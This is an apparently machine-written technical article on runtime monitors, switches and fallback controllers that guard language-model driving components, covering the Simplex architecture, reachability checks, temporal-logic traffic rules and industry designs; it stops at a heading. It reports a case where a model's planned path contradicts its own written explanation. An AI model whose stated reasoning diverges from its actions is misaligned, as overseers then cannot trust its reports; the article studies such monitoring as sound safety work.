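# Runtime Verification and Monitoring of Language-Model Components in Safety-Critical Transport

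## Language models in vehicles and what a runtime monitor does

Runtime monitoring is a safety technique for vehicles partly controlled by a large language model. A separate program, the monitor, checks the model's outputs while the vehicle moves, and a simpler controller takes over when a check fails. Engineers working on cars, ships, aircraft and trains want this safeguard because language models sometimes produce dangerous outputs that testing before deployment did not reveal.

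*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a case at a simulated German city junction. A car approaches the traffic lights at 7.7 metres per second (about 28 km/h) with another vehicle ahead of it. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, a written description of the scene and the command "drive faster", and asked for three manoeuvres, best first. GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first, moving right at a steady speed second, and slowing down in the current lane third.

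For each proposed manoeuvre, the monitor computed the reachable set, which is all the states the car could be in at each moment of the next 2.5 seconds if it carried out the manoeuvre without a collision. The first proposal's set was empty after 2.4 seconds because every way of accelerating into the right lane ended in space that the vehicle ahead would occupy. The second proposal failed for the same reason. The third, slowing down, passed even when the monitor allowed for every movement of other road users that its assumptions permit. When the researchers added three German traffic rules, on safe distance, needless hard braking and the speed limit, the third proposal's set also became empty. The car was already going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking hard if the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. With no proposal left, the system carried out its fail-safe plan and braked to a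 standstill.

### The models and what they control

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next fragment of text. It usually picks each fragment partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video, and answers in text or passes its internal features to other software.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) also plans or controls the vehicle's motion. Developers typically start with a pretrained language model or VLM, feed it camera images, navigation cues, the vehicle's own motion and a text prompt, and add a final stage that turns the result into a path or control commands (*VECTOR-Drive*, 2026). NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, studied in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), has ten billion parameters and produces a short written explanation followed by a path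 for the next 6.4 seconds.

A "language-model component" is any part of a transport system whose output comes from a language model. Such components interpret scenes, explain decisions and generate actions, according to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026). *DriveVer* (2026) divides the driving systems into those where the model gives high-level advice to a separate planner and those, like Waymo's EMMA, where it predicts the path directly. The form of the output affects how easily a monitor can check it. "Slow down, stay in lane" can be translated into a formula that software checks against the car's dynamics, and a path can be compared with a map. A sentence about what is in front of the car is harder to check because it can only be compared with the scene.

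### How an output can be dangerous

The most basic failure is to get the scene wrong. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) reports models that missed a vehicle making a U-turn directly ahead in the rain, and one that described a tram where there was none. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) tested three models on street images from Boston and found invented, missed and miscounted objects. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) argues that overlooking a pedestrian or a traffic sign can be worse than inventing something irrelevant, so it keeps a separate score for images in which the model omits at least one safety-critical object.

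*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips of rare events, about half of them collisions. Another language model graded each answer on whether it identified the event, its cause and the road users responsible. GPT-5 had the best score on any prompt, 46.52%, but scored 31.19% when the prompt only asked for a detailed description and didn't hint at danger. Models fine-tuned on driving data did worse than the general ones, averaging 10% at most.

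GPT-5 did much better at a yes-or-no question, flagging an unusual or dangerous event in 97.83% of clips. This figure overstates its ability because every clip in the set contains such an event, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100%. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. The difference between detecting an event and identifying it still matters, because a skidding lorry and a child at the kerb require different responses.

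A second danger is planned motion that no vehicle could carry out. Language models do not capture vehicle dynamics well, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier systems whose models output waypoints directly and produced paths that a car could not follow. *FeaXDrive* (2026) shows a learned planner producing turns too sharp to steer and paths that stray off the drivable surface. When a car receives such a path, its actual motion will differ from what the planner assumed.

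Models also break traffic rules. A VLA trained to imitate human drivers gets comparatively few examples of braking for red lights, and these hardly affect an error averaged over all its driving. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) changed the training to emphasise them and cut overshoot of the stop line at red lights from 7.3% to 6.8%, a small gain for a targeted fix. Training with direct feedback from written rules did more in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), raising the pass rate on the encoded rules from 92.9% to 97.6%, though about one check in forty still failed.

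VLAs that explain themselves can also fail by planning a path that contradicts the explanation. In one case from Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo planned a path that turned left into the kerb, contrary to the manoeuvre in its written reasoning. The researchers collected 150 explanations with their paths and judged 100 of the explanations to be true to the scene, safe to follow and coherent. The path did not match the explanation in 26 of those 100 cases. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so 26% is not an estimate of how often mismatches happen in ordinary driving. The link between mismatch and danger is the more interesting result, although it rests on nine unsafe paths.

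Finally, a model's answer can be good but arrive too late. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that the software and graphics chips that run neural networks are designed to be fast on average, without a guaranteed maximum response time. Response times therefore vary widely, especially when several networks share a chip. If the model runs in a remote data centre, its response time also depends on the connection. At 7.7 metres per second, a one-second delay means that the car carries out a plan made for a position almost eight metres behind it.

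### Proof, testing and runtime verification

Ideally, engineers would prove before deployment that none of this can happen, and for small neural networks they sometimes can. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites tools that can verify networks of the size common in control tasks. One example is a proof of safety properties for an emergency-braking controller combined with a mathematical model of the vehicle.

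Such a proof covers every input within a stated set, which is difficult to achieve for language models. The models are so large that the calculation is intractable, and their inputs are so open-ended that nobody can write down the set of all street scenes. The property is also hard to state, because "never hit a pedestrian" is about people and their movements, while the network receives pixels and words. Whether the car hits anyone also depends on the planner, the brakes and other road users, so a theorem about the network alone would do little to establish that the car is safe. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, adds that developers keep updating these models and that their outputs vary from run to run. A proof about one version may not apply to the next.

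Testing avoids these obstacles by running the system and observing what happens, but it covers only the runs someone carried out. A car that has handled ten thousand junctions may still fail at the next one, particularly if it is unusual.

Runtime verification checks the run in progress rather than all possible runs. Engineers write a formal specification, often in temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. Lin and colleagues, for instance, express "stop" as a formula meaning that the car eventually comes to a standstill and remains there. The monitor then checks the running system against the specification. It needs access only to the model's outputs and the state of the vehicle, not to the model's internals, so a ten-billion-parameter network is no harder to monitor than a small one that produces the same kind of path.

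The guarantee is therefore narrower, covering only what the specification includes and the monitor can observe. If the specification omits cyclists, the monitor will allow a manoeuvre that endangers one. Zheng and colleagues note that some properties depend on hidden physical states or on future behaviour, and that others take too long to compute while the vehicle is moving.

### The loop of model, monitor, switch and fallback

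A verdict does not stop a car. Runtime assurance is the combination of a monitor with a switch and a fallback controller that together keep an untrusted controller within safe limits:

```
            +--> language model --- proposal ----+-----> SWITCH ---> vehicle
            |                                    |        ^  ^
sensors ----+--> monitor <-----------------------+        |  |
            |       |                                     |  |
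            |       +---------- accept / reject ----------+  |
            |                                                |
            +--> fallback controller ---- safe manoeuvre ----+
```

The language model proposes an action, and the monitor checks it against the specification and the current state of the vehicle. If the action is acceptable, the switch passes it on. Otherwise the switch connects the fallback controller, which might brake, hold a distance or, on a drone, hover. A missing answer also triggers the fallback. In SanDRA, for example, the fail-safe plan runs if the connection to the model is lost or a manoeuvre is rejected. Zheng and colleagues describe this arrangement as separating capability from authority, meaning that however capable the model is, its control over the vehicle is conditional on passing the check.

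This design, called the Simplex architecture, is much older than language models. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) for factories and defence systems that had to keep running while their software was being replaced. The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. But the copies share the same design errors, and voting makes upgrades awkward. A new program installed on a minority of the computers is always outvoted, and one installed on the majority makes the system fail if it has a bug.

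Simplex removes the requirement that the controllers agree. They may behave quite differently as long as each meets the safety requirements, and the old, trusted controller takes over if the new one fails to meet them. In a demonstration, the team balanced an upright pendulum by computer and invited the audience to put bugs into the control program while it ran. The bugs could not make the balancing worse than it would have been under the trusted controller.

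Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without a proof. The programmer lets the fast program rearrange the list but not alter the items, checks that the result is in order, and sets a timer. If the answer is wrong or late, the programmer uses the slow program. The output is always correct whatever the fast program does, because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it.

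Driving has no such clear check, because nobody can tell on the spot whether a steering command is "correct". Sha instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the complex controller's other commands. This test is weaker than correctness, but it is enough for safety if the monitor knows the state of the system, as the 1995 design assumes. That assumption is easy to meet for a pendulum, whose angle a sensor can read, but it is the weakest part of the argument on a street, where the relevant state includes a pedestrian behind a parked van.

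### Language models as the monitored part and as an aid

Ferrando separates two roles for language models in this field. In the first, the model drives or advises, and a formal monitor guards its outputs. In the second, the model helps with the monitoring. It might translate a traffic regulation from plain language into temporal logic, or forecast what is likely to happen next so that the monitor can react sooner. Ferrando gives the example of a model that has learned from driving logs that braking is likely once a pedestrian appears near a crossing.

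The second role reintroduces the original problem, because a language model that aids the monitor can also hallucinate. Ferrando therefore proposes that monitors still be built and their verdicts enforced formally, and that the monitor discard the model's forecasts when they prove unreliable. No experiments yet support this proposal, and in practice the two roles are already less clearly separated. Yu and colleagues use language models to judge whether Alpamayo's path matches its explanation, so language models fill both roles in one system.

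### Catching the output, and catching it in time

A runtime monitor is worth having only if it catches dangerous output early enough for the fallback to prevent harm.

The first concerns missed detections, where the monitor raises no alarm on a dangerous output, and false alarms, where it raises one on a safe output. A monitor that rejected every output would miss no dangerous ones, but the vehicle would never use its language model. *Real Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* therefore gives the switch two aims, never to let the system enter an unsafe state and to use the complex controller as much as possible. Whether an alarm counts as false depends on the specification. In the junction case, slowing down in lane was free of collisions for the whole 2.5 seconds, but the monitor still rejected it once the traffic rules were in force. That rejection was a correct detection under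 the traffic rules, though it would be a false alarm if only collisions counted.

The second question is about lead time, the interval between the alarm and the harm that would follow without intervention. GPT-4o's first proposal would have led to a collision within 2.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues assume the car can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, so a stop from 7.7 metres per second takes about 1.3 seconds. That leaves about one second for the model to generate its answer, the monitor to compute and the brakes to respond.

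Looking further ahead would give more time to react but cause more false alarms. If a forecast covers everything other road users might do, the area it covers grows with every time step until it fills the road, and then no manoeuvre passes the check. In motorway simulations, Lin and colleagues looked 3 seconds ahead when they assumed the most likely movements of other vehicles, but only 1.6 seconds ahead when they allowed for all permitted movements.

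## Deciding how much control the language model gets

Before engineers write any checks, they decide what kind of output the language model sends to the rest of the vehicle. The model might send hints to a separate planner, set the parameters of a conventional controller, choose from a list of manoeuvres, plan the path, or operate the steering and brakes. Each option gives the model more control than the one before, so the vehicle can use more of the model's ability, but a bad output can also do more damage.

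A language model's outputs can be easier to check when it has more control. A model that plans a path has more control than one that only describes the road, but a path is a list of positions and times that software can test against physics and a map. A monitor can compute almost nothing from a description such as "the road ahead looks dangerous."

### From hints to steering commands

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses a VLM to give its planner hints. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes around it may be clear, so a planner that looks only for free space would drive past. A VLM that recognises the fire can prompt the planner to turn around or take another route.

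A monitor can discard a hint that arrives too late and check the planner's path exactly as it would without the model, but it cannot verify that the hint is true. A false report of a fire causes a detour, but a false report that a police officer is waving the car through a red light is more serious. A monitor that enforces red lights must either block a manoeuvre that an officer may have ordered or waive the rule based on a hint it cannot verify. Designers can avoid this problem by letting hints make the car more cautious but never less, though the car will then sometimes stay stopped when an officer is waving it through.

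Hints can also take the form of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that acquire their meaning during training. A diagram by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows the VLM passing both text and embeddings to the planning network. Engineers cannot readily write rules about embeddings, so a monitor can check only part of the VLM's influence on the path.

A model that sets parameters adjusts a conventional controller, which still drives the vehicle. Suppose a cruise controller keeps a gap of *h* × *v* to the vehicle ahead, where *v* is the car's speed and *h* is a time gap in seconds. When the model detects a wet road, it raises *h* from 1.5 to 2.5, which increases the gap from 30 to 50 metres at 20 metres per second. If the model's output is late, the controller keeps using the last accepted value.

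The monitor's check is simple, because it only has to keep *h* within a permitted range, say 1 to 3 seconds. This check does not establish whether 1.5 seconds is enough for a given road. Checking each setting separately can also allow a bad combination, such as a short gap with a low limit on braking. The main drawback is that the model can only adjust behaviour the controller already has, so it cannot make the car turn around in front of a fire by changing *h*.

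A model that chooses from a list of manoeuvres influences what the car does next. GPT-4o did this in the junction case, where SanDRA checked each manoeuvre it proposed. Alpamayo 2 Super, the largest of NVIDIA's open driving models, can produce similar outputs, which NVIDIA calls meta-actions. They cover steering, speed and lane choice, and include "yield", "stop" and "change lanes". According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the Alpamayo models, a classical planner can take meta-actions as instructions.

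A monitor can confirm that a manoeuvre is on the list and calculate whether the car can carry it out safely, but it cannot easily determine whether the manoeuvre is a sensible response to the scene. On NVIDIA's internal test sets, Alpamayo 2 Super's meta-actions had an overlap score of about 75% with the reference labels for steering and 62% for speed. A mismatch is not necessarily dangerous, since slowing down and holding speed may both be safe, but the planner should still not treat the model's choice as reliable.

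The list may also lack manoeuvres that human drivers use, such as edging forward to see past a parked van or moving half a lane over for a cyclist. Designers can add these, but they must define each one precisely enough for software to check.

A model that outputs a trajectory decides where the car will be at each moment. The Alpamayo models output 64 points, one for each tenth of a second. Internally, they represent the path as a series of accelerations *a* and curvatures *κ*, where curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn. Software converts these into positions with the unicycle model, a simple description of a vehicle with position (*x*, *y*), heading *θ* and speed *v*:

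```
dx/dt = v cos θ      dy/dt = v sin θ
dθ/dt = v κ          dv/dt = a
```

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first of these models, argues that this representation suits vehicle control better than writing waypoints as text, which is slow and has no geometric constraints. The equations rule out a sideways jump but do not by themselves limit the car's sideways acceleration, which a monitor can calculate as *v*²*κ*. A turn of 20 metres' radius at 5 metres per second requires 1.25 metres per second squared, which is comfortable. The same turn at 15 metres per second requires 11.25, more than ordinary tyres can usually provide even on a dry road.

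The monitor can also compare the path with the map and with the positions of other road users, but a path through an undetected pedestrian will still pass these checks. The restriction limits the model only slightly, because the model still plans the whole movement and a conventional controller keeps the car on the path between updates.

Under direct control, the model outputs steering and acceleration commands. If it outputs a whole sequence of them, a monitor can calculate the resulting path and check it. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes Alpamayo as generating a series of actions, which software then turns into a trajectory. The difference between direct control and trajectory output is therefore smaller than it sounds. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company trained Alpamayo "from camera-in to actuation-out"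 (Axios, *ChatGPT moment for physical AI*, 2026), but the published models output a trajectory.

A model that outputs only the command for the present instant is much harder to monitor, because software can't determine from that command what the model will do next. Software can still check that the command is within the limits of the steering and brakes, and apply Sha's test of whether the simple controller could recover afterwards. But a small turn to the left might avoid a pothole or begin a lane change into another car, and a monitor that allows for the worse case will interrupt many harmless movements. The advantage of this design is that the model keeps all of its ability, including quick corrections that a fixed path would delay.

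### Waymo's hints and its checking layer

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* says that vision-language models (VLMs) respond too slowly to control a car in real time and judge positions and distances too poorly without help. Waymo therefore limits the VLM's role by dividing the work between two networks. A sensor-fusion encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar so that the car can react quickly. A slower VLM, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both networks feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory.

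The largest versions of these networks are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce their abilities, a method called distillation. The onboard software mirrors the structure of the large model, which suggests that a small VLM runs in the car, although Waymo doesn't say so directly in either of its two posts.

A separate validation layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based. It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

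Engineers can prove that a formal monitor applies its specification correctly, but a learned checker's verdict depends at least partly on training, so it can fail in situations the training did not cover, just like the model it checks. Some of Waymo's checks, such as a limit on braking, may be exact calculations, but deciding whether a traffic law applies at a cluttered junction probably involves learned judgement. Waymo does not explain in the posts which checks are learned, how often the layer rejects a trajectory or how many rejections are false alarms.

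The layer may also share information with the networks it checks. The world decoder both generates the trajectory and supplies signals for validating it. If the encoders miss a pedestrian, those signals could reflect the same mistake.

### Two driving systems in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA gives its neural network more control. According to the company's launch announcement, its DRIVE AV software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end network for the core driving. Such a network turns sensor data into a planned motion without hand-designed stages in between. A second driving system, which NVIDIA calls a "classical safety stack", runs in parallel as a guardrail.

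A product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety system, includes a diagram in which a modular system with separate stages for perception, prediction and planning runs alongside an end-to-end model (NVIDIA, 2025). Safety guardrails then send the controls either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan from the modular system. This is the Simplex architecture with a complete driving system as the fallback controller.

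NVIDIA has described two triggers for intervention, one of which is low confidence. Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" then returns control to the simpler system, according to TechInformed (2026). This should help in unfamiliar scenes, but it will miss cases where the network is confident and wrong.

The other trigger is a set of fixed rules. In a June 2026 post on robotaxis, NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can still be wrong.

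NVIDIA's statements conflict on whether a language model drives the CLA. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the CLA as the first passenger car "featuring Alpamayo". TechInformed, reporting on the same event, also described Alpamayo as running in parallel with the rules-based system. But NVIDIA's reference page, last updated in August, lists "Alpamayo runs in the vehicle" among common errors. According to the page, the published models are teachers that run in data centres, and NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled versions around late 2026 or early 2027.

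The August page is later and more specific, so it deserves more weight. According to that page, the CLA runs an end-to-end network but none of the published Alpamayo models, which were used at most to help develop its software. The largest of them, Alpamayo 2 Super, would not fit in the memory of DRIVE AGX Thor, the in-car computer NVIDIA intends for the distilled versions. It used about 76 gigabytes in NVIDIA's test with seven cameras, and Thor has 64.

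However, a smaller VLA can run in a car. *Alpamayo-R1* reports road tests in which the system responded in 99 milliseconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels about two metres in that time. Waymo's remark that VLMs are too slow therefore does not hold for every design. Alpamayo saves time by generating the path with a specialised decoder instead of writing it out as text.

A distilled model still needs a monitor. NVIDIA runs the student models with TensorRT Edge-LLM, a framework for large language models, which suggests that the students are still language models. A student can also make mistakes that its teacher does not, so testing the teacher does not show that the student is safe.

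The CLA also has a human fallback. Its system is Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, so the driver must supervise it. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, links the two-system design to the car's top rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme. That rating covers crash protection and driver assistance, but it does not measure how often the classical stack catches the end-to-end network's errors.

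A guardrail has a harder job at Level 4, where the car does all the driving under specified conditions and cannot rely on a person to step in. In October 2026, Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA announced plans for Level 4 "robolimousines" that would use NVIDIA's Alpamayo Stack as the driving software and Halos as a parallel safety system. Zurvas (2026) notes in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* that the announcement gave no models or dates.

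### What Chinese carmakers disclose

Chinese carmakers already sell cars that a VLA drives under a human driver's supervision. Li Auto has given the language model more control over time. The abstract of a company talk at an NVIDIA conference, *VLA* (2025), describes an earlier system that paired a fast end-to-end network with a slower VLM, much as Waymo does. Li Auto had delivered that system in more than 400,000 cars. The newer system combines the network and the VLM in a single VLA, which also determines when to use slower reasoning. Li Auto released its VLA driver model in August 2025, according to 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025).

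XPeng has gone further with VLA 2.0, which drops the language step between perception and action and generates physical actions directly, as ArenaEV's *VW to be the launch customer of XPeng's new VLA 2.0* reports. At a briefing in August 2026, XPeng announced a new version for cars with its more powerful computers and a distilled "Lite" version for cars with a single Turing chip. Lei Tech, which attended, reports that the chip runs large models at an average of just over 20 tokens, or text fragments, per second. At that rate, a 30-token explanation would take about a second and a half, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel 30 metres. Removing the text avoids this delay, but a monitor then has no written reasoning to compare with the path.

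Neither Lei Tech's account of the XPeng briefing nor Li Auto's abstract mentions a separate rule-based check on each trajectory. Lei Tech's account covers the model's memory, predictions, speed and training data. CarSifu's *Xpeng unveils next-generation autonomous driving system* lists relying less on "rigid rule-based systems" among the aims of XPeng's design.

This silence is only weak evidence that the checks do not exist. Launch events and conference abstracts are meant to promote the model, and a carmaker may not want to advertise the software that overrules it. Li Auto also sells a separate emergency-steering function, which might prevent a collision at the last moment, but that is different from checking every plan before the car follows it. Outsiders cannot tell from these disclosures what, apart from the driver, would stop a bad trajectory in either company's cars.

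Research co-written by Kun Zhan, who leads Li Auto's work on foundation models, suggests that corrective rules are common in the field. In *Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write that imitation learning struggles to teach a model physical rules, and that existing methods often rely on complex rules to refine the model's output. They treat these corrective rules as a limitation of existing methods, but the difficulty of teaching physical rules through imitation is also a reason to have them.

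### The dispute over separate checks

Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end system, which turns raw images into steering commands, is too opaque to trust without an independent check. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, adds that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot "hit refresh" after a mistake. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, he says Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates.

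That is relevant experience from a company with more than 200 million driverless miles. But Waymo's posts do not compare its system with and without the validation layer, so its overall safety record cannot show how much the layer contributes. Axios also points out that stricter safety standards would favour Waymo over newer rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi.

Developers of end-to-end systems object to hand-designed software partly because it limits learning. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that a unified network "eliminates manually engineered interfaces", which lets developers train all its parts together on large amounts of data. A hand-designed stage can discard useful information. If perception software passes on only a pedestrian's position and speed, the planner cannot account for the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. In its safety report, NVIDIA similarly says that end-to-end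 driving avoids "overcomplicated pipelines" and handles real-world situations more holistically.

Hand-written rules can also be brittle. Waymo describes human assumptions built into software this way, and gives this as a reason for using fewer, larger models. For example, a rule against crossing a solid white line is usually sensible, but a car may need to cross one to pass a broken-down lorry. A monitor that enforces the rule literally will override that manoeuvre and leave the car stuck.

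The objection about learning is much stronger against hand-designed stages inside the driving system than against a check at the end, because developers can train the whole system jointly and still check its output separately. Waymo trains its model end to end, so corrections can pass through all its parts, and the model also outputs explicit objects and road features that the validation layer can use. NVIDIA's safety report likewise promotes end-to-end driving and recommends adding guardrails and estimates of uncertainty.

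The objection that a checker may override good manoeuvres is harder to answer because it depends on the checker's rates of false alarms and missed detections. Neither Waymo's posts nor NVIDIA's give these rates for their production systems.

Better models reduce the need for intervention without removing it. Huang expects reasoning to break rare situations down into ordinary ones that the car can handle. *Alpamayo-R1* provides some support for this. Its reasoning model had 25% fewer close encounters in simulation than a version that only planned trajectories, but that still left three-quarters of them. For now, the case for a separate check on each trajectory is stronger than the case against it, provided engineers also measure how often the check stops a good manoeuvre.

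### Choosing an interface

Designers should give the model only as much authority as its task requires. If the model is mainly useful for recognising unusual scenes, sending hints to the planner may provide most of the benefit. It needs to plan a trajectory if it is mainly useful for the movement itself, such as negotiating a crowded junction. Its authority should also depend on response time, since a model that takes a second to answer can advise a planner but should not steer the vehicle.

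| Interface | What a monitor can check | What it cannot check | What the model loses | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints to a planner | Age of the hint; the planner's final path | Whether the hint is true; the meaning of embeddings | Any direct say in the movement | The planner already drives safely alone, and the model is slow |
| Controller parameters | Range and rate of change of each value | Whether the values suit the scene | Any behaviour the controller lacks | A conventional controller does the job but needs adjusting to conditions |
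| Listed manoeuvres | Whether a safe way to carry out the manoeuvre exists | Whether the manoeuvre is a sensible response | Fine or unlisted movements | Engineers can define every manoeuvre the vehicle needs |
| Trajectory | Cornering, braking, map limits, collisions with detected objects | Conflicts with objects that the monitor has not detected | Corrections between updates | The model responds in about a tenth of a second, and the monitor has its own view of the scene |
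| Direct control signals | Steering and braking limits; whether the fallback could still recover | What the model will do next | Nothing | The fallback can recover from any single command, for example at low speed on a closed site |

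## Writing safety rules that a monitor can check

A monitor can stop a language model from breaking a traffic rule, provided engineers write the rule as a formula that software can evaluate from measurements. Putting the rule in the model's prompt is easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will obey. Lin and colleagues added plain-language versions of the German rules on safe distance, needless braking and speed limits to GPT-4o's prompt and tested it on 800 scenes recorded in city traffic. GPT-4o's first choice was safe slightly more often, but its choices matched those of the human drivers no better than without the rules.

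### From a sentence of law to a formula

Germany's road traffic code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2022), generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Software cannot evaluate "far enough" or "suddenly", and the code gives no exact distance for cars. According to Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a German legal reference, courts use rules of thumb. One is half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 45 metres at 90 km/h. Another, for fast roads, is the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, which is 37.5 metres at the same speed.

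Engineers start by replacing the vague words with quantities, a step called concretisation. A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. The safe distance is therefore the car's own stopping distance, minus that of the vehicle ahead, plus the distance the car covers before it starts to brake:

```
d = v²/(2|a_ego|) − v_lead²/(2|a_lead|) + v·t
```

Here *t* is the reaction time. Lin and colleagues assume that their car brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared, that the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 12, and that *t* is 0.4 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), then *d* = 52.1 − 26.0 + 10.0, or about 36 metres, which is close to the 1.5-second rule and well below half the speedometer reading. The distance is sensitive to these assumptions. If a wet road limits the car's own braking to 5 metres per second squared, *d*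 rises to about 46 metres.

The next step is to define predicates, which are statements about the current state that are either true or false. The distance rule needs one predicate for "this vehicle is ahead of ours" and another for "the gap is larger than *d*". Finally, a temporal operator says when the statement has to hold:

```
G ( precedes(lead, ego) → gap > d )
```

G means "always" and the arrow means "if … then". The formula requires that at every moment, if there is a vehicle ahead, the gap exceeds *d*.

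Most traffic rules also have exceptions. When another car cuts in, the gap may be too short through no fault of the driver behind. Lin and colleagues leave this case out for simplicity, but a monitor that applied their formula literally would raise an alarm at every tight cut-in. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) handles exceptions by adding them to the "if" part of the rule, so the rule applies only when there is no exception.

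Finding the exceptions takes legal research as well as logic. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, drew their motorway rules from the German code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, wrote each rule with its vague terms intact, then defined those terms precisely. This order lets a lawyer check a rule's structure before anyone debates the numbers. They worked in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and generated the monitor's code from it, which removes one source of human error.

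### "Always", "eventually" and the end of the plan

The logic that Lin and colleagues use is called linear temporal logic over finite traces. A trace is a sequence of states, such as the car's predicted position and speed at each tenth of a second. Formulas consist of predicates joined by "not" and "and", from which "or" and "if … then" follow, plus two temporal operators. G*φ* means that *φ* holds at every remaining step of the trace, and F*φ* ("eventually") means that it holds at one or more of them. Engineers can combine the operators to describe manoeuvres:

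```
keep speed:         G ( |acceleration| ≤ 0.2 m/s² )
stop:               F G ( |speed| ≤ 0.1 m/s )
move to left lane:  F G ( in left lane )
```

Rules that a vehicle must obey mostly use "always". Descriptions of what another vehicle might do, such as cutting in and then braking, more often use "eventually" and "until", as *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) notes.

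On a finite trace, "F G stopped" is true whenever the car is stationary at the last step, even if it stopped only at that step and would move off immediately afterwards. The formula can also reject a reasonable plan. A car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared from 7.7 metres per second takes almost four seconds to stop, so it does not satisfy the formula if the trace ends after 2.5 seconds.

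Plain linear temporal logic also has no convenient way to express durations, so *TR2MTL* (2024), a framework for translating traffic rules with language models, uses a logic that has time limits. Signal temporal logic also has time limits and works with continuous quantities such as distance and speed. F[0,2]*φ* means that *φ* must hold at some point in the next two seconds. An engineer could use it to require a car to restore a safe gap within two seconds of a cut-in.

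Signal temporal logic can also measure how far a rule is from being broken, a quantity called robustness. The calculation follows the structure of the formula:

```
robustness of (x > c)      =  x − c
robustness of (not φ)      =  −(robustness of φ)
robustness of (φ and ψ)    =  the smaller of the two
robustness of (G φ)        =  the smallest value over the period
robustness of (F φ)        =  the largest value over the period
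```

A positive value means the rule holds, and a negative value means it does not. Suppose both cars keep to 25 metres per second while the gap shrinks from 42 metres to 39 and then 37. With *d* at 36 metres, the margins are 6, 3 and 1 metres. The robustness of "always keep a safe distance" is the smallest of these, 1 metre. If the next reading is 34 metres, the robustness falls to −2 metres.

A monitor that reports only true or false gives no warning until the gap drops below 36 metres. One that tracks robustness can warn at a margin of, say, 3 metres, but it raises more false alarms. The time remaining depends on how fast the margin is shrinking as well as on its size. A margin of 1 metre lasts ten seconds if it shrinks by 0.1 metres per second, but only a tenth of a second if it shrinks by 10 metres per second. Combining rules is also difficult, because engineers must put distances and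 speeds on a common scale before a monitor can take the smaller of "3 metres" and "2 km/h".

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

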